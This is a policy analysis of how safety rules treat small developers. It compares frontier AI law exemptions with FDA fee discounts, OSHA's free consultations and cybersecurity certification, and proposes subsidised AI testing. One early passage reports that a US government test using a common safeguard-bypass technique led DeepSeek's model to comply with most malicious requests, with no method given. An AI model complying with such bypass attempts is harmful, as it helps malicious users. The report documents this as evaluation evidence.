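DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its V3 model in December 2024 and followed it in January 2025 with R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, calculated from the model's published size and the amount of text it was trained on. That is about a third of the threshold Anthropic proposed and a thirtieth of California's.

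The gap between the thresholds and the compute needed for a capable model should keep growing. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods, not more compute. Smaller developers can use many of those methods once someone publishes them. Compute still limits these developers, because running experiments to find better methods and serving a model to millions of people are both expensive.

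DeepSeek's models were also easier to misuse than American ones. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tried a common technique for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is an American agency and was comparing American companies with a foreign rival, and DeepSeek differed from those companies in more than size. But the difference in compliance is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

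Large companies don't always test well either, even though they can afford to. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed seven major developers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, was among the four that didn't.

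Smaller developers also sometimes take precautions that the law does not require. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, removed animal and plant viruses from the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA that it released in February 2025. Training Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, far below every threshold. A specialised biology model might fall outside SB 53 even above 10^26 operations, because the law covers only models designed for general use.

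These precautions depended on the developers' own judgement, and nobody outside had to check them. Both organisations released their models' weights, so other people can train the models further on the missing material. The thirty-person laboratory in the earlier example would not be legally required to have anyone test how easily users could restore such abilities.

This evidence shows that low revenue and low training compute are poor signs of safety, but not that exempt developers have caused more harm than large ones. Most small developers make products that couldn't contribute to a catastrophe, and an attacker can also misuse a large company's model.

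Anthropic concedes in its framework that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capability. But somebody would have to test a model to find out whether it crosses such a threshold, which would bring back the cost that the exemption was meant to avoid.

A cheap first test could solve much of that problem. Suppose 50 small developers train models that might have dangerous abilities. Full audits at $200,000 each would cost $10 million. If the government instead paid for basic checks at $20,000 each, then full audits of the five most worrying models, it would spend $2 million. A basic check would miss some dangers, especially those that appear only after further training, so evaluators would also need to look at the training data and release plans. Even so, this seems a much better use of public money than subsidising a full audit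 for every small firm.

### What exempt developers still face

Hospitals and banks may insist on test results even from an exempt developer. Once large developers have yearly audits, some customers may expect one from every supplier. An exempt developer without an audit could then lose business, much as websites dropped smaller suppliers in the first weeks of the GDPR. A developer that gives its model away faces less of this pressure, because the people who download it have no contract to negotiate.

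Other laws apply regardless of a developer's size. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes false claims about its product's safety. Privacy, discrimination and medical device laws also cover AI products. Anthropic's framework would still let injured people sue under state law, and would not treat compliance with the federal rules as a defence.

In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) writes that Sacks prefers product liability to a system in which companies need approval. Constantin notes that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under them, a person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The rules also apply to small firms, including American ones that sell in Europe. However, if a manufacturer uses a small firm's software as a component,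 the two can agree that the manufacturer won't recover the compensation it pays from the small firm.

Liability has clear advantages over compulsory audits for most small firms. It costs a careful firm little until something goes wrong, and it lets the firm decide which tests to buy. The maker of the pharmacy assistant knows better than a legislator whether a ten-day test would prevent most wrong doses.

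Liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets. Suppose a small developer has assets of $2 million, and its model has a 2% chance of causing $50 million in harm. A $150,000 audit that cut that chance to 1% would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so it would be well worth buying. But because the developer can't lose more than $2 million, the audit would reduce its own expected loss by only $20,000, and the developer would have no financial reason to pay for it. A company with $10 billion in assets would face the full $50 million loss and would buy the audit.

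So the threat of a lawsuit works least well on the firms that these laws exempt. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer with enough money to pay a $50 million claim would care about the full risk and could offer a discount for an audit. But insurers would have to estimate the chance of rare disasters from very few past cases, and a high premium could burden a start-up as much as an audit. A grant of $130,000 would also change this developer's decision, and would cost much less than the harm it would prevent.

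## Reduced review fees for small medical device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, holds small firms to the same safety standard as large ones but usually charges them a quarter of the review fee. The frontier AI laws, by contrast, exempt small firms. The FDA's discount makes a real difference to a very small firm's bill, but the fee is a minor part of the cost of getting a device approved, and cutting it doesn't reduce delays.

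### What the FDA charges

New devices that need a review mostly take one of three routes. For a moderate-risk device, a company usually files a 510(k), which shows that the device is similar to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists, the company can file a De Novo request. Makers of the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page gives these fees for October 2026 to September 2027:

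| Fee | Standard | Small business | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | $21,490 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 | $143,265 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | $477,549 |
| Yearly report on an approved high-risk device | $22,286 | $5,572 | $16,714 |
| Yearly registration of a site | $13,785 | $13,785 | None, except in hardship |

The FDA counts a company as small if its gross receipts or sales, including those of its affiliates, are $100 million or less. If they are $30 million or less, the company also pays nothing for its first premarket approval application. Money from investors doesn't count towards either limit, so a start-up that has raised $300 million but sold nothing is under both.

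To prove its size, an American company sends the FDA its latest federal tax return and those of its affiliates. If the FDA accepts them, it issues a decision number, which the company puts on the cover sheet of its application. The company has to qualify again every fiscal year, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026). A company that applies without the number can't later get back the difference between the standard and reduced fees, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fees* page. For a De Novo request, that difference is $143,265.

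Suppose the company that makes the pharmacy assistant has $1 million in revenue and wants its product to recommend treatments. If the FDA treated the product as a new type of device, the small-business reduction would cut the De Novo fee from 19% of the company's revenue to just under 5%. A company with $101 million in revenue would pay the full fee, which is 0.2% of its revenue.

### Who pays for the discount

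The law sets a formula for how much the FDA should raise from device fees each year, so a discount for some companies means higher fees for others. Suppose the FDA needs $10 million from 100 identical applications. Without a discount, each applicant would pay $100,000. If 40 applicants are small and pay a quarter of the standard fee, the standard fee has to rise to about $142,900, and the small firms pay about $35,700. Compared with a system without discounts, the small firms save 64% rather than 75%, and the other applicants pay 43% more.

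Small firms also cover part of the cost themselves through the registration fee. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the base revenue target rose by 14% for 2027, review fees by 10% and the registration fee by 21%. At the current rate, a small company with one site that files one 510(k) in five years would save $21,490 on the review but pay almost $69,000 in registration fees over that period.

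The next fee agreement, due to start in October 2027, would remove some of this burden. Under the plans, the FDA would let qualifying American small businesses skip the registration fee without proving financial hardship, and would collect more from foreign companies.

### How much of the cost the fee makes up

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) cites a 2010 survey in which manufacturers put the average cost of the 510(k) process at $24 million and of premarket approval at $75 million. The small-business discount would save less than 0.1% of the 510(k) cost and about 0.6% of the premarket approval cost. Even a complete waiver would save less than 1% of the cost of premarket approval. Manufacturers had a reason to report high costs, but if premarket approval actually cost a tenth as much, the waiver would still cover only about 8% of it.

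Clinical trials take up much of the time and money. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) covers 27 devices that the FDA approved after a priority review, for which the median length of the main trial was three years. A start-up with expenses of $100,000 a month would spend $3.6 million in that time, more than seven times what the discount saves on a premarket approval fee.

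Fee relief can matter more for software. If the pharmacy company spent $400,000 on a clinical study, $300,000 on its own staff and $100,000 on consultants, the standard De Novo fee would bring the total to $991,000. The discount would cut that by 14%. Testing an AI product is usually quicker than testing a heart valve, so a discount on an AI audit could cover a larger share of the total cost than most device discounts do. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices, 928 of them made by start-ups, so FDA review hasn't shut start-ups out, although nobody knows how many others gave up.

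Rogers also studied the effects of lighter FDA reviews. After the FDA moved some established device types from its strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and FDA submissions for them rose by 200% compared with similar types. The increase was largest among smaller and less experienced firms, and Rogers found no significant rise in injuries or deaths. But the FDA had years of safety records for these devices, which a regulator wouldn't have for a new AI product. When the FDA removed most requirements from lower-risk devices, safety improved most at larger firms, which couldn't use bankruptcy to escape large claims for damages.

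### The cost of going first

A company with a new kind of device may also wait longer for a decision. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk devices submitted between 1977 and 2007 and approved by the FDA. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes, such as drug-eluting stents. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the first was approved, adjusting for differences in company, medical specialty, year, experience and eligibility for faster review.

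The first device spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer under review. Stern estimated that for a device with the 2010 survey's average development cost of $94 million, tying up the money for that long costs at least $6.7 million. That is more than ten times the standard fee for premarket approval.

Stern then tested whether the FDA was slow because the technology was unfamiliar. Some devices were first in their product code but worked much like devices the FDA had already approved. Among 183 heart devices, being first in a code added five to seven months even after Stern controlled for whether the technology was new. New technology itself had no detectable effect, but that estimate is very imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a delay of several months.

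Unclear instructions seem to be a larger part of the problem. When the FDA published guidance on what to submit for four groups of heart devices, average approval times fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months. Stern's most cautious estimate, which compares these devices with similar ones that had no guidance, is a reduction of 6.1 months, or 41%. Only 15 of the devices came after the guidance, and the FDA chose which groups to cover, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, applicants pay nothing for written guidance, and it helps everyone who applies later. AI regulators could likewise publish exactly what evidence an evaluator needs.

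Stern's evidence that the delay discourages small firms is weaker. Privately held companies with revenue of no more than $500 million and no larger owner made up 7% to 17% of the pioneers in heart devices and 14% to 23% of the companies that followed, depending on how Stern treated later acquisitions. The gap is in the expected direction, but it wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level under any of the three definitions of a small firm. The data also exclude companies that abandoned their devices before approval.

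### Europe's shortage of assessors

When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, the notified bodies that assess the devices had to requalify. Medtech Insight's *New German Notified Body Designated Under EU's MDR* counted 26 that had done so, compared with 50 before. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' association Team-NB, counted 18 in 2020 and 42 in 2023.

By February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications, according to ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. More than half of the applications had led to neither a certificate nor a rejection. The EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly to keep those devices available in hospitals. Even so, more than half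 of European device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to a consultancy study described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

A combined assessment of a device and its maker's quality system takes 13 to 18 months at 60% of notified bodies and longer at most of the rest, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. A start-up spending €100,000 a month would spend €1.3 million to €1.8 million while it waited, which few fee discounts would offset.

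More assessors would shorten only part of the wait, because the manufacturer is working on its file for 58% of that time. Incomplete applications are the most common reason for rejection. Small firms do not always wait longer than large ones. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) describes an industry survey in which small and medium-sized firms typically waited three months for a review of their technical documents to begin, while large companies waited six. The review itself took about 14 months for both groups.

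The European Commission has proposed making notified bodies discount their fees by 50% for micro firms and 25% for small ones, according to Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR Reform Proposal COM(2025)1023*. Team-NB objects that notified bodies shouldn't have to "sponsor" small firms. If a notified body earned €10 million in fees, a quarter from micro firms, a quarter from small firms and half from larger ones, the discounts would cost it €1.9 million. It would have to charge its larger clients 38% more to make up the loss.

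Notified bodies compete with one another, so those clients could switch to one that serves few small firms and has no discounts to recover. The FDA doesn't have this problem, because an American manufacturer can't take its premarket approval application elsewhere. The AI Act's reduced assessment fees have the same weakness as the Commission's proposal. A shared fund that paid notified bodies for the discounts would remove their reason to avoid small clients, but someone would still have to train more assessors.

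### A similar fund for AI developers

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an American AI regulator whose approval developers would need before training any model above a compute threshold, tentatively 10^26 operations, and again before releasing it. Developers would pay fees, and some of the money could subsidise small and new firms. The proposal doesn't set a subsidy rate or define a small firm. It calls the burden on small firms a "shallow challenge" on the grounds that few of them would need approval and subsidies could help those that do.

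Few small firms would need approval at first, because 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at the chip speed and price used earlier for Anthropic's threshold. Hardly any company with less than $100 million in sales could pay that without rich investors. A fund that copied the FDA's sales limit could end up subsidising start-ups that have such investors, so it would also need a spending test like Anthropic's.

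*Certified Safe* also warns that a fixed threshold would catch many more firms over time, but this confuses a model's abilities with the compute used to train it. The paper cites a forecast that a model with the abilities expected at 10^26 operations would cost only $1 million to train by 2028. Much of that predicted saving comes from methods that need fewer operations, so the model would fall far below the threshold and need no approval. *Certified Safe* also suggests that the rule could eventually cover anyone with a few chips, although a single current chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. If hardware prices halved every two years and nothing else changed, the $140 million training run would still cost $35 million in four years.

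A fixed threshold would therefore keep the subsidy cheap but miss small developers with dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to include them would cost much more. If each approval cost a firm $2 million and the fund paid 75%, the fund would spend $7.5 million to help five small firms and $150 million to help 100. Ten large developers could afford the $150 million at $15 million each. Finding enough reviewers would be much harder. If each approval took two and a half years of specialist work, 100 approvals would take 250 person-years, a large share of what today's few hundred specialist evaluators could do in a year. Even with a generous subsidy, small AI firms could then face a queue like the one in Europe.

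### Would large developers gain influence by paying?

Every five years, the FDA and the device industry negotiate the fees and what the agency will do in return (Chen, 2026, *MDUFA VI*). The latest draft covers fees, review procedures and the FDA's work on AI-enabled devices, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Companies therefore have a say in how the FDA works, but paying a fee doesn't entitle them to approval.

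An AI regulator would probably depend on each payer much more than the FDA does. One standard premarket approval fee is about 0.15% of the FDA's base target for device fees. If ten developers each paid a tenth of an AI regulator's $100 million budget, losing one could force the regulator to cut staff. These companies would also employ many of the people who best understood the technology. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that fees could give industry too much influence over the regulator but doesn't explain how to prevent it.

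In another chapter, Stern examined how financial ties to industry relate to the votes of outside experts who advise the FDA on new products. Experts with such ties were about 18% more likely to support a new device, but no more likely to support a new drug. The difference for devices came from experts with ties to the applicant's competitors, not to the applicant. Stern suggests that these experts may have wanted the first device approved because it would make approval easier for similar products. Stern calls the analysis preliminary, and experts' personal ties could affect decisions differently from fees paid to an agency.

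Even a pooled fund can depend on its largest contributors. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the levy in law for several years, requiring a reserve large enough to cover the loss of a major contributor, and keeping contributors out of decisions about tests. Small developers and the public would also need to take part in any negotiation over procedures, since large companies could otherwise use their fees to bargain for rules that suit their products.

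## Free workplace safety visits for small employers in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces American workplace safety rules, offers small employers free, voluntary safety visits, whereas the FDA gives small firms a discount on a mandatory review. State agencies and universities have run OSHA's On-Site Consultation Program since 1975, mostly with federal money, and their consultants can't fine anyone for what they find.

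In return for the free visit, the employer must fix serious hazards by an agreed date. An employer who refuses may face an ordinary OSHA inspection. Subsidised AI testing could adopt the same terms, although the evidence that OSHA's compulsory inspections prevent injuries is much stronger than the evidence that its free visits do.

### How a visit works

The programme's rules, OSHA's *29 CFR 1908 Consultation Agreements* (2024), allow a consultant to visit only if the employer asks. Small firms with the most dangerous work get priority. An employer can limit the visit to one machine or one chemical, but must also deal with any other hazard the consultant notices.

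If a cabinet maker with 30 staff asks for a visit to its whole workshop, the consultant explains the employer's obligations, walks through the workshop, reviews its safety routines and may measure dust or noise. The employer must let the consultant talk to individual workers. If the workers have a union, its representative can join the tour. The employer receives a written report within 20 working days of the closing meeting, according to OSHA's *Consultation Policies and Procedures Manual* (2023).

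If the consultant finds a saw without a guard, the consultant and employer might agree that the employer will fit one within two weeks and keep workers off the saw until then. The employer is not fined, but must display the list of serious hazards where workers can see it for three working days or until the hazards are gone, whichever is later.

If the supplier delivers the guard late, the employer can get an extension by showing that it tried to meet the date and is protecting workers in the meantime. If the employer refuses, the programme's manager notifies OSHA's regional administrator or the state's equivalent, who has five working days to decide whether to refer the firm for enforcement. For an imminent danger, such as a trench about to collapse on workers, the employer must get people out at once. If the employer does not, the consultant ends the visit, and the administrator has one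 working day to decide whether to refer the firm.

OSHA postpones routine inspections while the employer fixes the hazards, but it still investigates deaths, complaints and imminent dangers. A clean report is no defence if an inspector later finds something the consultant missed. The EU's AI sandboxes offer more protection, since companies that act in good faith are exempt from fines.

The visit is free, but the employer pays for any repairs. If the cabinet maker needs a $40,000 dust extraction system, asking for a visit could commit it to buying one. Employers who suspect they need the most expensive repairs therefore have the most reason not to ask. Similarly, a free red-team test worth €20,000 could oblige a start-up with monthly costs of €100,000 to delay its launch by two months.

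### A break from routine inspections

Employers that meet further requirements can join the Safety and Health Achievement Recognition Program (SHARP). According to OSHA's *Safety & Health Achievement Recognition Program* page, new members must have no more than 250 employees at the site and fewer than 500 across the company. They must also request a full visit, fix every hazard the consultant finds, run a proper safety programme and keep their injury rates below the national average for their industry.

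OSHA then exempts the site from routine inspections for up to two years, and can renew the exemption for up to three years at a time. A firm that nearly qualifies can have routine inspections deferred for up to 18 months while it meets the remaining requirements. OSHA can still inspect either kind of firm in response to a death, a formal complaint or an imminent danger.

SHARP members must also tell the state's consultation office before they change working conditions or introduce new hazards. An AI version would depend heavily on this rule, because AI audits go out of date quickly.

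OSHA also had trouble keeping large companies out of SHARP. It found that subsidiaries of multinationals, some with tens of thousands of employees or more, were taking part. In November 2014 it told companies above the size limit to move to a programme for larger firms, but four months later it let existing members stay. A subsidy for small AI developers should count parent companies and affiliates towards its size limit from the start, because taking a benefit away later is much harder.

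### What the visits cost and find

The figures below come from OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, is the latest with a final count of visits.

| Fiscal year | Federal funding | Visits | Federal cost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $61.3 million | 22,199 | $2,760 |
| 2026 | $63.2 million | 22,557 (expected) | $2,800 |
| 2027 (request) | $63.2 million | 22,106 (expected) | $2,860 |

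The federal government repays states 90% of most of their costs, so the full cost in 2025, including the states' share, was roughly $3,070 a visit. That year, 19,361 of the visits were first visits, and the rest were for training or follow-up. The total cost divided by first visits alone was about $3,500.

That is cheap compared with AI testing. At the British day rates quoted earlier, $3,070 would buy less than two days of AI penetration testing. A thousand ten-day tests at £1,600 a day would cost £16 million.

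In fiscal year 2016, consultants identified more than 106,000 hazards in nearly 28,000 visits, according to BIC Magazine's *OSHA's On-Site Consultation Program* (2017). That is just under four per visit. At the same rate, the 2025 visits would have found about 84,000 hazards at a federal cost of around $730 each. But a count of hazards doesn't measure how many injuries the visits prevented, since an unguarded saw counts the same as a missing label.

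The programme also reaches few firms. OSHA estimates that the country has five million small employers, so visiting each of them once would take about 260 years at the 2025 rate.

### Do the visits prevent injuries?

There seems to be no strong national evaluation of the free visits. OSHA estimates that they bring economic benefits of $1.5 billion a year, or about $68,000 a visit. To check that estimate, researchers would need to know how many injuries the same employers would have had without a visit, because employers who volunteer may already be making their workplaces safer.

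OSHA's manual describes a study of small Ohio firms that achieved SHARP status. After they worked with the consultation programme, their average number of compensation claims fell by 52% and the average cost per claim by 80%. Firms had to get their injury rates below the industry average to qualify for SHARP, so the study included only successes. The manual also reports an 88% fall in claims per million dollars of payroll. For the group as a whole, both falls in claims could be correct only if payroll had roughly quadrupled. More likely, a few firms with very large improvements dominate one of the averages.

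The programme's records can also overstate how promptly employers fix hazards. In an older audit, *OSHA Consultation Program*, the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General objected that OSHA counted a correction as timely if it came within 14 days of the latest due date, including all extensions. A hazard originally due for correction in March could therefore count as fixed on time in September if its deadline had been extended.

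Economists have tested compulsory inspections much more rigorously. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state chose at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random choice matters because inspectors often visit after a bad year, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firms' survival.

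The same researchers then studied a federal programme that chose by lottery which of the most dangerous workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection that took place prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries.

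The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates the effect at 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, or 9%. The longer period explains part of the difference. The lower estimate is also not adjusted for the 24% of comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected within the next three years.

An inspection cost about $3,400, so OSHA spent between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented. To match that, a free visit costing $2,760 would have to prevent 0.65 to 1.9 serious injuries, ignoring inflation. Few small employers have that many to prevent. The 9% estimate implies that the inspected workplaces would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries each over five years, whereas the cabinet maker might expect one or two.

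None of these studies shows that advice works without the threat of a fine. An OSHA inspector arrives uninvited and can penalise the employer, so the results can't separate the effect of that threat from the effect of pointing out hazards. The studies are more useful as a guide to which firms to subsidise. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would help most. A fund for AI testing should look for developers whose products could do serious harm, rather than wait for the most conscientious ones to apply.

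### Keeping advice separate from punishment

The consultation programme has its own managers and normally keeps the names of employers who ask for help from enforcement staff. OSHA's *Relationship to enforcement* rules make exceptions for employers who refuse to fix serious hazards and those who want their inspections postponed.

In 1999, OSHA proposed weakening this separation by requiring states to hand over consultants' reports on request for use in enforcement cases. States and employers almost unanimously predicted that participation would fall sharply without confidentiality, according to OSHA's *Consultation Agreements* (2000). OSHA dropped the proposal. It can now demand a report from an employer only if it has independent reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard uncorrected, created it again or lied to the programme.

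The predictions came from people who wanted confidentiality, and nobody tested them. But they are plausible, because an employer who can get the same advice from a private consultant has little reason to invite a visit that could lead to a fine.

OSHA required employers to post a list of the hazards found so that workers could see it. Employers objected that lawyers, competitors or disgruntled staff could use the list against them. OSHA kept the requirement but left minor hazards off the list, and promised not to inspect a firm because of a complaint based on the list as long as the firm was meeting its obligations. Some states already required employers to share the findings, and this hadn't hurt those states' programmes. This suggests that employers object much less to telling workers about hazards than to telling regulators who can fine them.

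However, because the visits are confidential, the consultant may know for weeks that the saw's design is faulty while workers elsewhere use the same model without a warning. OSHA can reduce this problem by collecting data from the visits to evaluate the programme, which lets it learn which hazards are common without punishing the employers who revealed them.

OSHA acknowledges in its manual that the free visits also depend on effective enforcement to make employers comply. An employer who never expects an inspection has less reason to ask for advice or follow it. Yet the Trump administration's budget request for 2027 would cut federal inspections to 22,040, 27% fewer than in 2025, according to ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts*. There would be slightly more free visits than federal inspections, although states also carry out inspections.

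### When a subsidised AI test finds a severe flaw

OSHA's rules are a good starting point for small AI developers, but AI differs from workplace safety in three ways. A workshop's hazards mostly threaten its own staff, who can read a notice on the wall, whereas an AI product can harm people outside the company. Publishing the details of a flaw could also help attackers. And a developer that has released its model's weights can't take them back, so agreeing on a repair date may not help.

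The right deadline therefore depends on whether people are already exposed and whether the developer can still stop the harm. A programme could adapt OSHA's one-day and five-day limits like this:

| Finding | Who should know, and when | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy assistant is giving customers dangerous doses | The developer at once, the pharmacies within a day, and the regulator if the fault is still live after that | Switch off answers about doses until a retest |
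| An unreleased model could help somebody make a pathogen | The developer at once, and a government testing body in confidence within five working days | Hold the release until a retest |
| A model with the same flaw is already public | The developer and the government body on the same day | Stop distributing it and help to limit the damage |
| The assistant sometimes gives the wrong opening hours | The developer, in the final report | Fix it when convenient |

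If the flaw is in a rented model, the evaluator should also tell the company that built it, because other products may have the same problem. The public could get a summary after the repair, without instructions for repeating the attack.

Existing reporting laws leave a gap. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most small developers are below the law's compute threshold, and a flaw that has hurt nobody often won't count as an incident. The subsidy contract would have to fill the gap by letting the evaluator notify a named body if the developer misses its deadline. That body might have no power to act against developers that no safety law covers, so the contract could also require those developers to repay the grant.

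Suppose 60 small developers would accept a free confidential test and one in five has a severe flaw. The tests would find 12 flaws. If 11 developers fixed theirs on time, the evaluator would report only the twelfth. Suppose instead that the evaluator had to report every severe flaw immediately to an agency that could impose fines. At least 55 of the 60 developers would still have to apply for the tests to find 11 flaws. If half of the 60 stayed away, the tests would find six.

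This supports confidentiality for ordinary flaws, such as a wrong dose that the developer can correct in a day. It is a weak argument for keeping quiet about a model that could help cause a pandemic, because one unreported flaw of that kind could do more harm than the other 11 combined. Reporting such flaws to a government testing body that can't impose fines is a reasonable compromise, since it should deter fewer applicants than reporting them to an enforcement agency.

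## Cybersecurity certification for small firms in Britain and the United States

OSHA's free safety visits depend on employers requesting them. A large customer has more power, because it can refuse to buy from suppliers that haven't shown they meet a standard. Britain and the United States both want small suppliers to show their computer systems are secure, but they divide the cost differently. Britain paid experts to help selected small organisations, including AI firms, get a fairly simple certificate. The Pentagon told many of its contractors to buy a much more demanding assessment themselves, then suspended that requirement in July 2026, four months before it was due to start.

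### Britain's certificate and the free help

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against the most common internet attacks. The certificate covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control over who can log in, and protection against malicious software. For the basic version, an organisation assesses itself and an assessor checks its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's equipment. Both certificates last a year, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

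In early 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began paying for some small organisations to get the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, which IASME runs for the NCSC. The Funded Cyber Essentials Programme started with charities and legal aid firms and added small developers of fundamental AI technologies in February 2024, according to IASME's *Helping vulnerable orgs ‘slam the door shut’ on most common cyber attacks* (2024). techUK's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Plus Scheme* records that the programme later admitted firms that applied AI to health, public safety or defence, and firms in fields such as quantum computing.

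Firms needed 1 to 49 staff. If they were British, the thirty-person laboratory and the maker of the pharmacy assistant would have qualified, but a company applying AI to recruitment probably wouldn't have. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme*, each firm got about 20 hours of remote help from an adviser, followed by the Plus audit. If a firm couldn't reach the standard, the adviser put as many of the controls in place as possible and listed the rest. The firm had to pay for any new software or equipment.

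At the rate quoted earlier for ordinary penetration testing, 20 hours of this advice would cost about £3,200, a fifth of the price of a ten-day AI test. The Plus audit would cost extra.

The programme also turned away firms that had held the Plus certificate since January 2023 or were already applying for it. This should have directed more of its support to firms that would not otherwise have paid for certification, although a firm that planned to apply the following year could still get it for free.

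The programme closed to AI and other emerging technologies in late March 2025. Some help continued elsewhere. The *NI Cyber Essentials Funded Programme*, for small organisations in Northern Ireland, still had three places open in December 2025. There seems to be no public count of the AI firms that took part.

### Does the certificate prevent attacks?

The official evaluation found that the certificate protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also use other security standards, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page. The best-known figure in its favour is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. In an October 2024 speech, a UK government minister said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

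The 92% figure doesn't prove that the certificate reduces insurance claims. According to the NCSC, it comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. Organisations that apply for a security certificate are probably more careful than average, so they would make fewer claims even without it. A firm may also be less likely to claim on a small policy it got for free than on one it chose and paid for. The five controls do block common attacks, so they probably account for some of the difference, but nobody can tell how much without comparing similar firms.

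Just over 31,000 organisations held the certificate in February 2024, out of more than five million that were eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. That is about 0.6%, but the comparison is a little unfair because roughly three quarters of British businesses have no employees. Among those that do, the share would be about 2%. Large firms are much more likely to hold a certificate than small ones.

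A small firm can have a sensible reason not to get certified. Suppose it has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it £50,000, which is an expected loss of £1,000 a year. Even if the certificate really cut that loss by 92%, the firm would save £920 a year. That would cover the basic certificate's fee of a few hundred pounds, but probably not several days of the owner's time as well. This calculation leaves out the firm's customers, who might lose much more than £50,000 if an attacker stole their records.

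### What the Pentagon asked for

The US Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, and roughly three quarters of them are small. Since 2016, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors weren't meeting them consistently. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it created in 2020 and simplified in 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

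| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract details not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical part of that information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

At Level 2, contractors with defence-related information need the outside assessor. All contractors must also confirm every year that they still comply.

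The first phase began in November 2025 and required only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have made an outside assessment a condition of winning many Level 2 contracts. The Pentagon suspended it on 13 July and set up a task force to review the whole programme, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, but for now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a few government checks.

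In September, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that more than half of over 1,100 industry responses supported the pause (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). In late October, the task force set out several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed the suspension, arguing that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, 2026).

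### The assessment and the rest of the bill

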